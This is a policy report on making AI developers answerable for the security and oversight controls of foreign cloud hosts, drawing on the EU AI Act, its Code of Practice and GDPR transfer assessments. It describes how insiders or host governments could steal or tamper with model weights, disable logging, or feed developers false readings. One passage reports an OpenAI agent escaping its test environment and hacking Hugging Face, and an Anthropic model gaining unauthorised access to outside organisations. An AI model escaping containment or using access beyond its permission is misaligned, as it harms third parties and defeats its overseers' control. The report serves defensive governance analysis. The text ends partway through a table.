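# Making AI developers legally answerable for the safety controls of foreign cloud providers

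## Why developers use foreign data centres, and what could go wrong there

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called model weights. These numbers are set during training, when thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. A model's developer is the company that trains it and places it on the market. Developers often rent data centres. For example, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that the company behind ChatGPT had leased a site that at full size would draw about as much power as ten nuclear plants produce.

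Some data centre operators are abroad, which makes it harder for a government to ensure that developers keep their models safe. The government can give orders to a developer that does business on its territory, but it cannot inspect a data centre in another country or discipline its staff. One option is to make the developer legally answerable for how well the operator protects and supervises the model.

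### The chain from developer to host state

The host is the company that owns or operates the data centre, and it is a foreign host when it operates outside the country imposing the duty. Its staff and subcontractors include guards, network engineers, and the technicians who replace failed servers. The government of the host state can order or force the host to act. The regulator that wrote the rule is in another country and has authority over the developer rather than the host.

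In practice the chain involves more parties than that. Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, is the first phase of a larger campus led by G42, an Emirati AI firm. Its American partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the man who controls G42 is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the host and its government are hard to separate. The Abu Dhabi government is also a customer. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, described agreements there that include public-sector uses of OpenAI's products, while funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A developer that had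 to assess this host would be assessing a business partner whose government buys the developer's products and may invest in the developer.

A host may also rent its capacity from a second host. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, signed a preliminary agreement in October 2026 to take up to 50 megawatts of data centre capacity from Humain, an AI firm owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). A developer that rented this capacity from Nebius would have a contract with a European company, but its weights would be stored in a Saudi data centre.

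### What the building holds

During training, the model's weights sit in the chips' memory, and the developer's software regularly saves copies to storage so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Each copy contains the model as it stood at that point. Once the model is serving users, every group of machines that answers requests holds a complete copy of the weights, along with users' questions and the model's replies. Logs record which accounts ran which jobs. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists the chips, proprietary software and training data as further valuable assets.

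According to the paper, answering requests works better close to the users, while training can happen almost anywhere. Developers therefore have a lasting commercial reason to run finished models abroad, and a finished model is what a thief would most want to steal.

Stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes a low-tech way to do it. Many data centres rent racks to several companies at once, an arrangement called colocation, and short-term local contractors constantly swap servers. A contractor or a neighbouring tenant could plant a device nearby or replace a component with an altered one. Flaws in shared software also sometimes let one tenant see into another's machines. According to Shah and Feldman, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of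 public data centres but only about a fifth of global computing capacity, which suggests that the danger is greater for a developer renting a few racks in Kuala Lumpur than for the tenant of a whole campus. They cite no case in which anyone stole weights this way.

Intruders could tamper with a model by changing its training data or a saved copy of its weights so that the finished model misbehaves in circumstances they choose. They could also switch off the software that logs who uses the model and for what. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, names both sabotage and theft as likely aims of China and Russia.

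The developer can also lose its ability to see or stop a job. From a distance it knows only what the host's network passes on, and it stops a job by sending a command that machines in the host's building must carry out. Someone who controls those machines can feed it false readings or ignore the command. No crime need be involved: governments may have lawful powers to make a company disclose data or alter its operations, as Brookings points out, and even close allies' legal systems do not always match American interests. (Destruction, which Iranian strikes brought to Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, is a separate danger, since it ends a job without handing anyone the model.)

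A host guards against these risks with safety controls. These consist of security measures against theft and tampering, and oversight measures such as logging, monitoring, incident reporting and the ability to stop a job.

### Why developers go abroad anyway

Construction speed is much of the reason developers use foreign data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. For a US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs about $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. Chips make up most of the total cost and are priced about the same everywhere, so how soon they start generating revenue matters more than local wages or land prices. The paper estimates that the time from approval to first operation is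 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

*If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises a common explanation: the Gulf has abundant, cheap energy, while American sites face permitting and grid limits. By Carnegie's estimates, cheap power helps, but getting power early helps more. Those estimates also put the UAE's advantage over a US site at only about 3.5 percent of lifetime value, which a prolonged war with Iran would turn into a deficit of 7.8 percent. The Carnegie paper describes its conclusions as tentative because much of the relevant cost data is proprietary.

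In the same model, a three-month delay costs the US site roughly $178 million, so a developer that has to check a host before moving in has a strong reason to want the check done quickly.

Opposition to data centres in the United States also gives developers a reason to look abroad. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, an article from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, and an Annenberg survey in which local opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Gulf investment is another reason. Brookings observes that the UAE and Saudi Arabia can use sovereign wealth to take stakes in AI infrastructure at a time when several leading developers depend on private capital.

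### How much compute stands abroad, and whose law reaches it

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public count of who runs data centres outside the United States. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries by putting a standard question to an AI search tool, then checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries by the third quarter of 2024, when collection ended. For each project they recorded the nationality of the operator, meaning any company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclose how many chips they hold, so the researchers used investment value, which totalled $360 billion, as a stand-in for computing capacity.

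| Operator | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic companies | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The first two columns differ because American companies' projects are larger on average. These companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half the money. This matters legally because a state can claim authority over what happens on its soil, under the territorial principle, and over its own companies wherever they work, under the nationality principle. Both the United States and the host country can therefore claim authority over an American cloud company's data centre in Europe. On this evidence, Shah and Feldman's statement that US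 regulators lack jurisdiction overseas is too broad.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate the total American reach. They take the 54 percent of world computing capacity on US soil and add 48 percent of the remainder, which gives 76 percent, or 80 percent for AI data centres. The AI figure is probably low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the US share of high-performance AI compute at around 75 percent in 2025, and using that number in the same formula gives a reach of about 89 percent. Other features of the study could bias the estimate in either direction. More than a third of the value has no known operator, and the search question was about "sovereign compute projects" and partnerships with large companies, which may have brought up well-publicised American deals more readily than ordinary commercial sites. Richardson and colleagues also stress that a legal claim is weaker than control,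 because a government's ability to enforce it depends on the company's cooperation and on agreements with the other state.

European regulators are in a harder position because the EU has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, according to the Carnegie paper. Under a rule written in Brussels, American data centres would count as foreign, so foreign hosting would be the normal case.

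The count also predates the data centre boom in the Gulf, where the leading hosts have ties to the local state. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi led by G42. By September 2026, people familiar with the plans had told Reuters that capacity beyond the first gigawatt would probably be split among several sites across the country, though G42 said work was progressing as planned. In December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that Khazna, a G42 company, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them.

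Saudi capacity is further off, as Humain's campus at Neom should open in phases from the end of 2027. Arab News gives its planned size as 360 megawatts, whereas MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) describes the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts. Humain has also added 50 megawatts for an American customer. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name the customer, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whose models will run there. Much of this capacity has yet to open, so a rule about hosts could still take effect before many of the tenants move in.

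### Three meanings of "answerable"

A law could make a developer answerable for its host in three ways. It could impose a duty of result, requiring the model to be secure wherever it runs. It could impose a verification duty, requiring the developer to check the host's safety controls, document the check and stop using any host that fails. Or it could impose liability for the host, making the developer pay for harm from the host's failures no matter how careful the developer was.

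Suppose a subcontractor's technician at a foreign data centre copies a model's weights while replacing a storage drive, and sells them. Under a duty of result, the developer is in breach because the weights were not secure. Under a verification duty, the regulator looks at what the developer did beforehand. The developer has met its duty despite the theft if it examined how the host screens contractors, tested that stored weights were unreadable without a key, recorded the findings and acted on them. If it signed the lease without asking any questions, it was already in breach before the theft. Under liability for the host, a court needs to establish only that the host failed and what the loss was. The developer pays, and may try to recover the money from the host under their contract.

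Each approach has drawbacks. Liability gives the developer the broadest incentive to choose hosts well, but it takes effect only once somebody discovers the theft and can prove the damage, and a stolen copy may never come to light. The damage could also exceed what the developer is worth. A duty of result can apply before anything goes wrong, as it does for the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, but the regulator then has to know whether a building abroad is secure. A regulator can enforce a verification duty at home by demanding the developer's file, without waiting for a theft. But the file can be thorough and still wrong about the building, particularly if the host chose what the developer saw or if the host's government can override every promise in the file.

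EU data protection law is the closest tested precedent for a verification duty when the host is outside the regulator's reach. Since 2020, it has required each company that sends personal data abroad to assess in writing whether the destination's law and practice would undermine the protection in its contract, even though European regulators have no authority over the government concerned. These regulators have fined companies that failed in this duty, so there are enforcement decisions to examine.

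## Duties that already reach a developer's rented infrastructure

The EU's AI Act already contains a security rule that applies to rented data centres. Article 55(1)(d) requires developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

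This wording does not mention ownership or location. On a plain reading, a rented data hall in Abu Dhabi becomes part of a model's physical infrastructure once the weights are on its machines, and the developer is responsible for security there as it would be in its own building. A developer could argue that the duty covers only equipment it controls, and no court has settled the question. Developers based outside the EU have the same duty if they place the model on the EU market, and they must appoint a representative in the EU.

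The EU amended the Act through a simplification law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law did not change the security rule in Article 55(1)(d). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change there, and the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) goes straight from amending Article 50 to amending Article 56. The change to Article 56 does matter for hosts, because it removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. That power would have been one way to make detailed rules about data centres binding.

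### The Commission's powers and their first use

Article 55 has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the Commission can now act through its AI Office to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

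The Commission can impose these fines only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This makes Article 55(1)(d) more like a verification duty than its wording suggests. If a host lost a model's weights, the developer's defense would depend largely on its records of what it had checked beforehand.

None of the powers on the list allows officials to enter a data centre. The Commission can test a model through a software interface and ask for its source code, but it will learn about the building only from the developer's answers. Elsewhere, the Act does let national authorities make unannounced on-site inspections of companies that test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions.

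The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* carried an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology. She said the Commission wanted to be sure that developers had good cybersecurity and good protection for the physical infrastructure of their models, above all so that neither people nor AI could steal a model. The first round therefore covered infrastructure, although she did not mention rented sites. A developer that ignores a request gets another one, and then risks a fine.

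By October the Commission had turned to containment. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In late November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reported that the Commission was questioning both companies.

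Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over these incidents because the Act exempts research, which in their view includes testing. The weights of a new model may be stored in a foreign data centre for months before the model goes on sale, and if the exemption covers that period, a theft during training might not breach Article 55. However, Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, which counts against this reading. Until the Commission or a court decides, the duty is most certain to apply to finished models that serve users from rented sites.

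Staffing will also limit how closely anyone looks at individual buildings. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### The Code of Practice at a rented site

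Article 55 does not define "adequate" cybersecurity. The most detailed explanation is in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for the European Commission, specifically in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while others have to show compliance by different means. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent computing capacity to other developers, but they signed as developers, so their commitments cover their own models, not their tenants'.

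Under Commitment 6, which covers security, signatories promise adequate protection for "their models and their physical infrastructure", which differs slightly from the wording of the Act. The more detailed measures cover every location where weights are stored, so a developer would struggle to argue that the second "their" limits the promise to buildings it owns. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if at least one openly downloadable model is more capable. As open models improve, a developer's older models therefore drop out of the commitment even while they are still running in data centres abroad.

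Under Measure 6.1, each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the developer expects, given what its models can do. The glossary describes the non-state attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the target.

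This baseline does not cover a host's government. That government may have far more money, and its officials may be able to enter the building legally. The developer would have to add it to its own list of expected attackers. A developer with a state-linked host like G42 has commercial reasons not to, particularly in a document it must describe to the AI Office.

Measure 6.2 commits signatories to the security measures in Appendix 4. Appendix 4.2, which covers weights the developer has not made public, is the most directly relevant to a rented site.

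| Aim | Measure in Appendix 4.2 | At a rented foreign site |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | Secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store weights | The developer knows which storage it has rented, but may need the host to say which physical drives hold it |
| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access management, with alerts | Someone who controls the host's machines may be able to block the alert |
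| Protect weights in transit and in storage | Strong encryption, with keys in a security chip | A stolen drive is useless without the key, but the chip that holds the key is in the host's server |
| Protect weights in temporary storage | Decryption only for legitimate use, and only into memory that does not keep data permanently | The developer's software can do this anywhere, but the weights are then readable in memory |
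| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing "as appropriate", with attestation | This is the main defence against the operator of the machine |
| Prevent unauthorised physical access | Access for required personnel only, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices | The developer needs the host's permission to inspect, and the host chooses most of the personnel |

The encryption measures would defeat the technician in the earlier example, who copies weights while replacing a storage drive. They do much less against a host that tampers with the server, because the server has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing addresses this by keeping the data unreadable to the operator while the chips process it. How far a developer can rely on remote attestation is a separate technical question.

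The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so confidential computing can be required in some cases even though the Code asks for it only "as appropriate". The less a developer can trust or inspect its host, the stronger the case that the technology is necessary. On this reading, the Code is stricter about a rented site in a country with wide surveillance powers than about the developer's own building. However, the developer makes this judgement first, and the AI Office sees it only in the developer's report or in reply to a request.

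The inspection measure has a different weakness, which is that signatories promise regular inspections of data centres but the Code does not specify who carries them out. The host's own guards could do it, but that would help little if the intruder worked for the host. On a shared site, the developer also has no say over the neighbouring tenant's staff. Measure 6.2 lets signatories replace any listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same aim, and gives a company's "digital infrastructure" as one possible reason. A developer without a right of entry could therefore offer a certificate from the host instead, if it justifies the substitution in its report to the AI Office.

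Appendix 4.4 commits signatories to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unpublished weights. A broad reading of "contractors" includes the people who replace drives at a rented site. But the stated aim is to stop insiders from gaining work-related access "with the Signatory", and a technician hired by the host's subcontractor does not work for the signatory. If the broad reading is right, a developer would need the host to disclose who its technicians are, and would have to rely on the records the host state allows an employer to see.

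Appendix 4.5 covers checks that the defences work, including simulated attacks, tests of staff integrity, and software that detects intruders on "all networks and devices". It also calls for independent outside security reviews, but only where the signatory's internal expertise is inadequate. A large developer with a capable security team could conclude that it never needs an outside review, even though its team may know little about a building it does not run. The glossary defines a reviewer as independent if it does not depend on the signatory, so an auditor whom the host chose and paid would qualify.

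The developer includes any outside reviews in its report to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A host can therefore keep its audit results from the regulator by sharing them with the developer under a confidentiality agreement. If someone steals the model weights, the signatory must make an initial report within five days of learning of the theft. The host has no deadline for telling the developer unless their contract sets one.

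No measure in the chapter calls for an assessment of the host state's law. The closest is a general commitment to reassess security arrangements when they have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A new law that forced hosts to hand over customers' data could prompt a reassessment, but only if the developer noticed the law and thought it relevant. Measure 7.7 lets signatories black out parts of their report to the AI Office where national security laws that apply to them require it. If the host state's secrecy rules apply to the developer, they could keep the AI Office from seeing the facts it would need to judge the host.

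### American rules on weights

In the United States, the main binding rules on protecting weights are state disclosure laws. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply with a general description that barely covers its rented sites. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least €15 million.

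SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a complete model were stolen from a developer's host, the developer would have to report it to the AI Office within five days under the Code, but might not have to report it to California. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also centres on a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois passed an act on securing weights in 2026.

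The federal government once planned a much more direct control. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also put the weights of the most capable unpublished models under export control, so a developer might have needed a government licence to store them in a data centre abroad. Data centre operators that wanted general permission to import large numbers of chips would have had to meet security requirements. The licensing office, rather than the developer, would have judged the host's country, and it would have had leverage over the host, which needed the chips.

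The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the department rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, including the export classification for model weights. At the same time, the department introduced a licence requirement for chips in data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This requirement restricts who may rent a data centre but does not regulate how well the data centre protects its tenants.

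The White House and the largest AI companies have a voluntary agreement in place of binding federal duties. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported the signing on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to prevent their systems from hacking others, and Meta's chief executive spoke of "robust internal controls". President Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

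The auditors' task under the agreement is to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They could do this without learning where the weights are stored. The companies' internal controls could still extend to hosts, since a company can hardly claim to control a model that someone else can copy. For now, a company that breaks the agreement faces no legal penalty.

### Developers' own commitments

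Some developers have addressed outside hosts in their own policies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version adopted in May 2025, set a security standard for models above a certain level of danger. The company had to document how those models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This is close to a self-imposed verification duty, because it extends the same standard to the host and requires a written record. However, the company both wrote the test and decided whether it had passed. The standard also did not cover state-sponsored attackers that specifically targeted the company, so a hostile host government was again largely out of scope.

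OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping model weights encrypted until they reach chips whose identity has been verified. It also called for strict separation between tenants, constant monitoring of data centres, and audit standards written specifically for AI infrastructure. These were proposals to the industry, not commitments about OpenAI's own cloud providers, but they show that a leading developer considered ordinary data centre security insufficient two years before its incidents in summer 2026.

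Such policies have some legal weight in California, where a developer must follow the framework it publishes. The state can enforce any specific promise, which gives a cautious company a reason to write less about its cloud hosts.

### The missing pieces

An effective duty on developers would need three things that these rules lack: an explicit obligation to assess the host, a standard for the evidence, and a rule for when to leave that host. Other parts of the AI Act contain partial models for each.

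Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment, must have a written agreement with any company that supplies services or components used in it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the developer needs to comply with the Act. This obligation will apply from December 2027 at the earliest, because the Omnibus postponed it. Article 55 has no equivalent, so the developer of a far more powerful model can rent a data centre without securing any right to information about it. Extending the supplier clause to these models would take only a modest drafting change, but it would not require developers to assess the information they receive.

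The most promising way to decide what evidence a developer needs is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draft at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the obligations it covers. The Code gives no such presumption, as the Omnibus confirms. A standard with requirements for rented sites could settle whether a host's certificate is enough, how recent an inspection must be, and whether the auditor may work for the host. The Commission can also adopt common rules on Article 55 itself, but only if the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, and the Commission has already judged it adequate.

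Under the Act, the representative that a foreign developer appoints in the EU must verify that the developer has fulfilled its obligations, including those in Article 55. If the representative has reason to believe that the developer is in breach, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. No comparable rule requires a developer to leave a host. Signatories to the Code go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and otherwise restrict or withdraw it, but the developer alone decides whether to move the weights to a safer facility. Even a short delay is expensive, so a developer that discovers a problem halfway through a training run has a strong incentive to decide that the host is still good enough.

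## How EU data exporters assess a foreign country

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to third countries, meaning countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The company that sends the data is the exporter, and the company that receives it is the importer. Under Article 44, a transfer must not undermine the protection the GDPR gives people.

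Articles 45 and 46 provide the two main ways to meet that condition. Under Article 45, the European Commission can adopt an adequacy decision, a finding that a whole country protects personal data well enough. Exporters to that country then need no assessment of their own. Without such a decision, Article 46 requires the exporter to provide "appropriate safeguards", and the people concerned must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. One accepted safeguard is the Commission's standard contractual clauses, a model contract in which the importer promises to protect the data.

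This safeguard is limited because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. If the importer's government orders it to hand over the data, the importer's promise to a European company may not protect that data.

### The Schrems II judgment

In June 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, asked the Irish data protection regulator to stop Facebook's Irish subsidiary from sending his data to the United States, arguing that US law and practice did not protect it from government surveillance. The regulator refused because the Commission had found that an American scheme called Safe Harbour gave adequate protection. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the Safe Harbour decision. *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), the CJEU's second judgment in the same dispute, is usually called Schrems II. It struck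 down the scheme that had replaced Safe Harbour and settled what exporters must do when they rely on the standard contract instead.

The court held that the GDPR covers a commercial transfer even if the destination's intelligence services may later process the data, so an exporter cannot argue that foreign national security is outside the EU's authority. It also held that people whose data goes abroad under the contract must have protection "essentially equivalent" to what they have in the EU. The foreign system need not be identical, and its protection is measured against the GDPR read together with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, rather than the law of any one member state.

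A law that allows government access to data meets this standard, and is compatible with the contract, if it goes no further than a democratic society needs to safeguard national security, defence or public security. An importer that obeys a law going further breaches the contract, even though it has no choice at home. The court applied this test to Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which obliges certain American companies to give intelligence agencies access to data they hold. It found that the section, as it stood in 2020, was not limited to what was strictly necessary.

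Because the contract cannot bind foreign authorities, the CJEU held that the exporter must verify case by case, with the importer's help where appropriate, whether the destination's law adequately protects the data. If the law falls short, the exporter must add safeguards, and if no safeguard is good enough, it must suspend or end the transfer. If the exporter fails to do so, the regulator must stop the transfer. The court rejected the argument that regulators could use this power only in exceptional cases.

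The court upheld the standard contract itself because it contained mechanisms for stopping a transfer when the importer could no longer keep its promises. The court quoted a passage of the GDPR stating that regulators may be unable to investigate activities outside their borders. Placing a duty on the exporter avoids that limit.

### What the contract requires

The European Commission rewrote the clauses after the judgment and published the current version in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914* (2021). In Clause 8, the exporter warrants that it has made reasonable efforts to establish that the importer's security and organisation are good enough. Clause 14 deals with the importer's country. An AI developer checking a host would likewise have to assess both the host and the country it operates in.

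Under Clause 14, both parties warrant that they have "no reason to believe" that the destination's laws and practices prevent the importer from complying. They must base this assessment on the circumstances of the transfer, the relevant laws and practices, and any extra safeguards, document it, and give it to the regulator on request. If the importer later has reason to believe that its legal position has changed, it must tell the exporter promptly, and the exporter must find a remedy or suspend the transfer.

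Clause 15 requires the importer to notify the exporter of any legally binding government demand for the data and of any direct government access it becomes aware of. The importer must check whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and disclose as little as it can. If the law forbids the importer to mention the demand, it must try to obtain a waiver, and it must in any case tell the exporter if it can no longer comply with the contract. The exporter might therefore receive a warning with no explanation, which would be enough to make it stop transferring data. But a government that wants secrecy has a reason to forbid the warning too.

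Clause 16 requires the exporter to suspend the transfer if the importer breaches the contract or cannot comply with it. If the importer does not restore compliance within a reasonable time, at most a month, the exporter may terminate the contract. The importer must then return or delete the data and certify any deletion. Where local law prohibits deletion, the importer can only promise to keep protecting the copy it holds.

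When the importer is a processor, meaning a company that handles data on someone else's instructions, Clause 8.9 gives the exporter the right to audit it at reasonable intervals or whenever there are signs of a breach. The exporter can conduct the audit itself or appoint an independent auditor, and the audit may include inspecting the importer's premises. The regulator can ask for the results. Under Clause 13, the importer also agrees to let the regulator audit it.

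The AI Act gives the developer of a powerful model no comparable right. The exporter's right to audit is still limited, though. The exporter may consider the importer's certificates when deciding whether to audit, so it can rely on those instead of inspecting. An inspector can check locks and access logs but may find no trace of a secret government order.

Besides imposing a verification duty, the clauses make the exporter liable for some of the importer's failures. If a foreign processor or its subcontractor harms people by breaching their rights under the contract, those people can claim compensation from the exporter, which can then try to recover the money from the importer.

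### The six steps, worked through for a payroll firm

The judgment did not explain how a company should assess a foreign legal system or which extra safeguards would work. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, published draft guidance in November 2020 and adopted the final version the following June. The final version, *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (2021), sets out a six-step procedure. Companies usually call the written result a transfer impact assessment.

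Suppose a payroll firm in Vienna calculates wages for several hundred European employers. It rents servers from a cloud provider in a third country that has no adequacy decision and whose intelligence service has broad powers.

Step 1 is to map the transfers. The firm lists which data goes where and who handles it, working from its contracts and the processing records that the GDPR requires most companies to keep. Storing data in a foreign cloud counts as a transfer, and so does letting someone abroad view data stored in Europe. The firm finds that the provider's servers run the monthly wage calculation and store nightly backups, and that a subcontractor's support engineers in another third country can open live records when something breaks. The firm also finds that it has been sending the medical reasons for sick leave, which the calculation does not need. It stops, because an exporter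 may send only the data that the purpose requires.

Step 2 matches each transfer on the map with a legal basis. If an adequacy decision covered the destination, the firm would only have to check that the decision remained in force. Article 49 of the GDPR allows exceptions for specific situations, but the EDPB says these cannot become the rule, and the firm runs payroll every month. It therefore signs the standard clauses. Because it acts on behalf of the employers, it uses the version for transfers between two processors, which lets the employers order the firm to suspend the transfer. The provider must bind its support subcontractor to essentially the same obligations.

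In step 3, the exporter assesses the country, looking first at published legislation and only at the parts that matter for the data in question. It does not have to judge the whole legal system, as the Commission does for an adequacy decision. The result may depend on the type of importer, the sector, the categories of data, whether the data is readable, and whether it will be sent on to other countries. A law is a problem if it does not respect the essence of fundamental rights or exceeds what is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

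In the example, the law lets the intelligence service order any communications company to hand over foreigners' data, and gives those foreigners no remedy in court. It is unclear whether a cloud provider that stores payroll records is a communications company under this law. The EDPB discusses a similar uncertainty about Section 702 and suggests the exporter can ask whether importers are allowed to talk about the requests they receive, whether this importer has received any, and whether court cases or reports by oversight bodies show requests to similar companies for similar data.

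The Viennese firm's provider says it has never received an order, but the country's law forbids companies from revealing such orders, so the firm cannot use the statement as evidence. Even where the law allows importers to speak, the absence of past requests can never be decisive by itself. The firm then finds a report by the country's own oversight body, which mentions orders to cloud companies for employment records. It concludes that the law applies in practice and that the contract alone is not enough. The firm records its assessment in a detailed report that includes the legal analysis, the people who took part, and the dates of the checks. Its legal representative should endorse the report, and a regulator may ask to see it.

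In step 4, the exporter either adopts supplementary measures that address the weaknesses found in step 3 or decides not to transfer the data. These measures can be technical, contractual or organisational, but the EDPB warns that contractual and organisational measures alone will generally not stop a government from accessing the data. The firm can encrypt its backups before sending them and keep the keys in Vienna. It finds no comparable measure for the wage calculation, because the provider's machines have to read the salaries, or for support, because the engineers see records on their screens. It moves both to a provider in Austria and leaves only the encrypted backups abroad.

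Step 5 covers formalities. The firm adds its encryption requirements to the contract without needing authorisation, because they do not contradict the standard clauses. If the provider had insisted on deleting the audit right, the contract would no longer have been the standard one, and the firm would have had to ask its regulator to approve it.

Step 6 requires the exporter to keep the assessment up to date by monitoring developments in the destination country, and to have a procedure for stopping transfers promptly. If the provider's country later banned strong encryption, the backups would no longer be protected, so the firm would have to stop sending them and the provider would have to return or destroy the copies it held. The EDPB uses a ban on encryption as its example of a case where transfers must stop.

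### Why storage passes and computation fails

The outcome for the Viennese firm follows from seven scenarios, or use cases, in an annex to the Recommendations. All seven assume the exporter has already found a problem with the destination's laws or practices.

| Use case | Main conditions | Effective technical measure? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encrypted storage, such as backups | The exporter encrypts the data before sending it, and the keys stay with the exporter or a trusted party in Europe or an equivalent jurisdiction | Yes |
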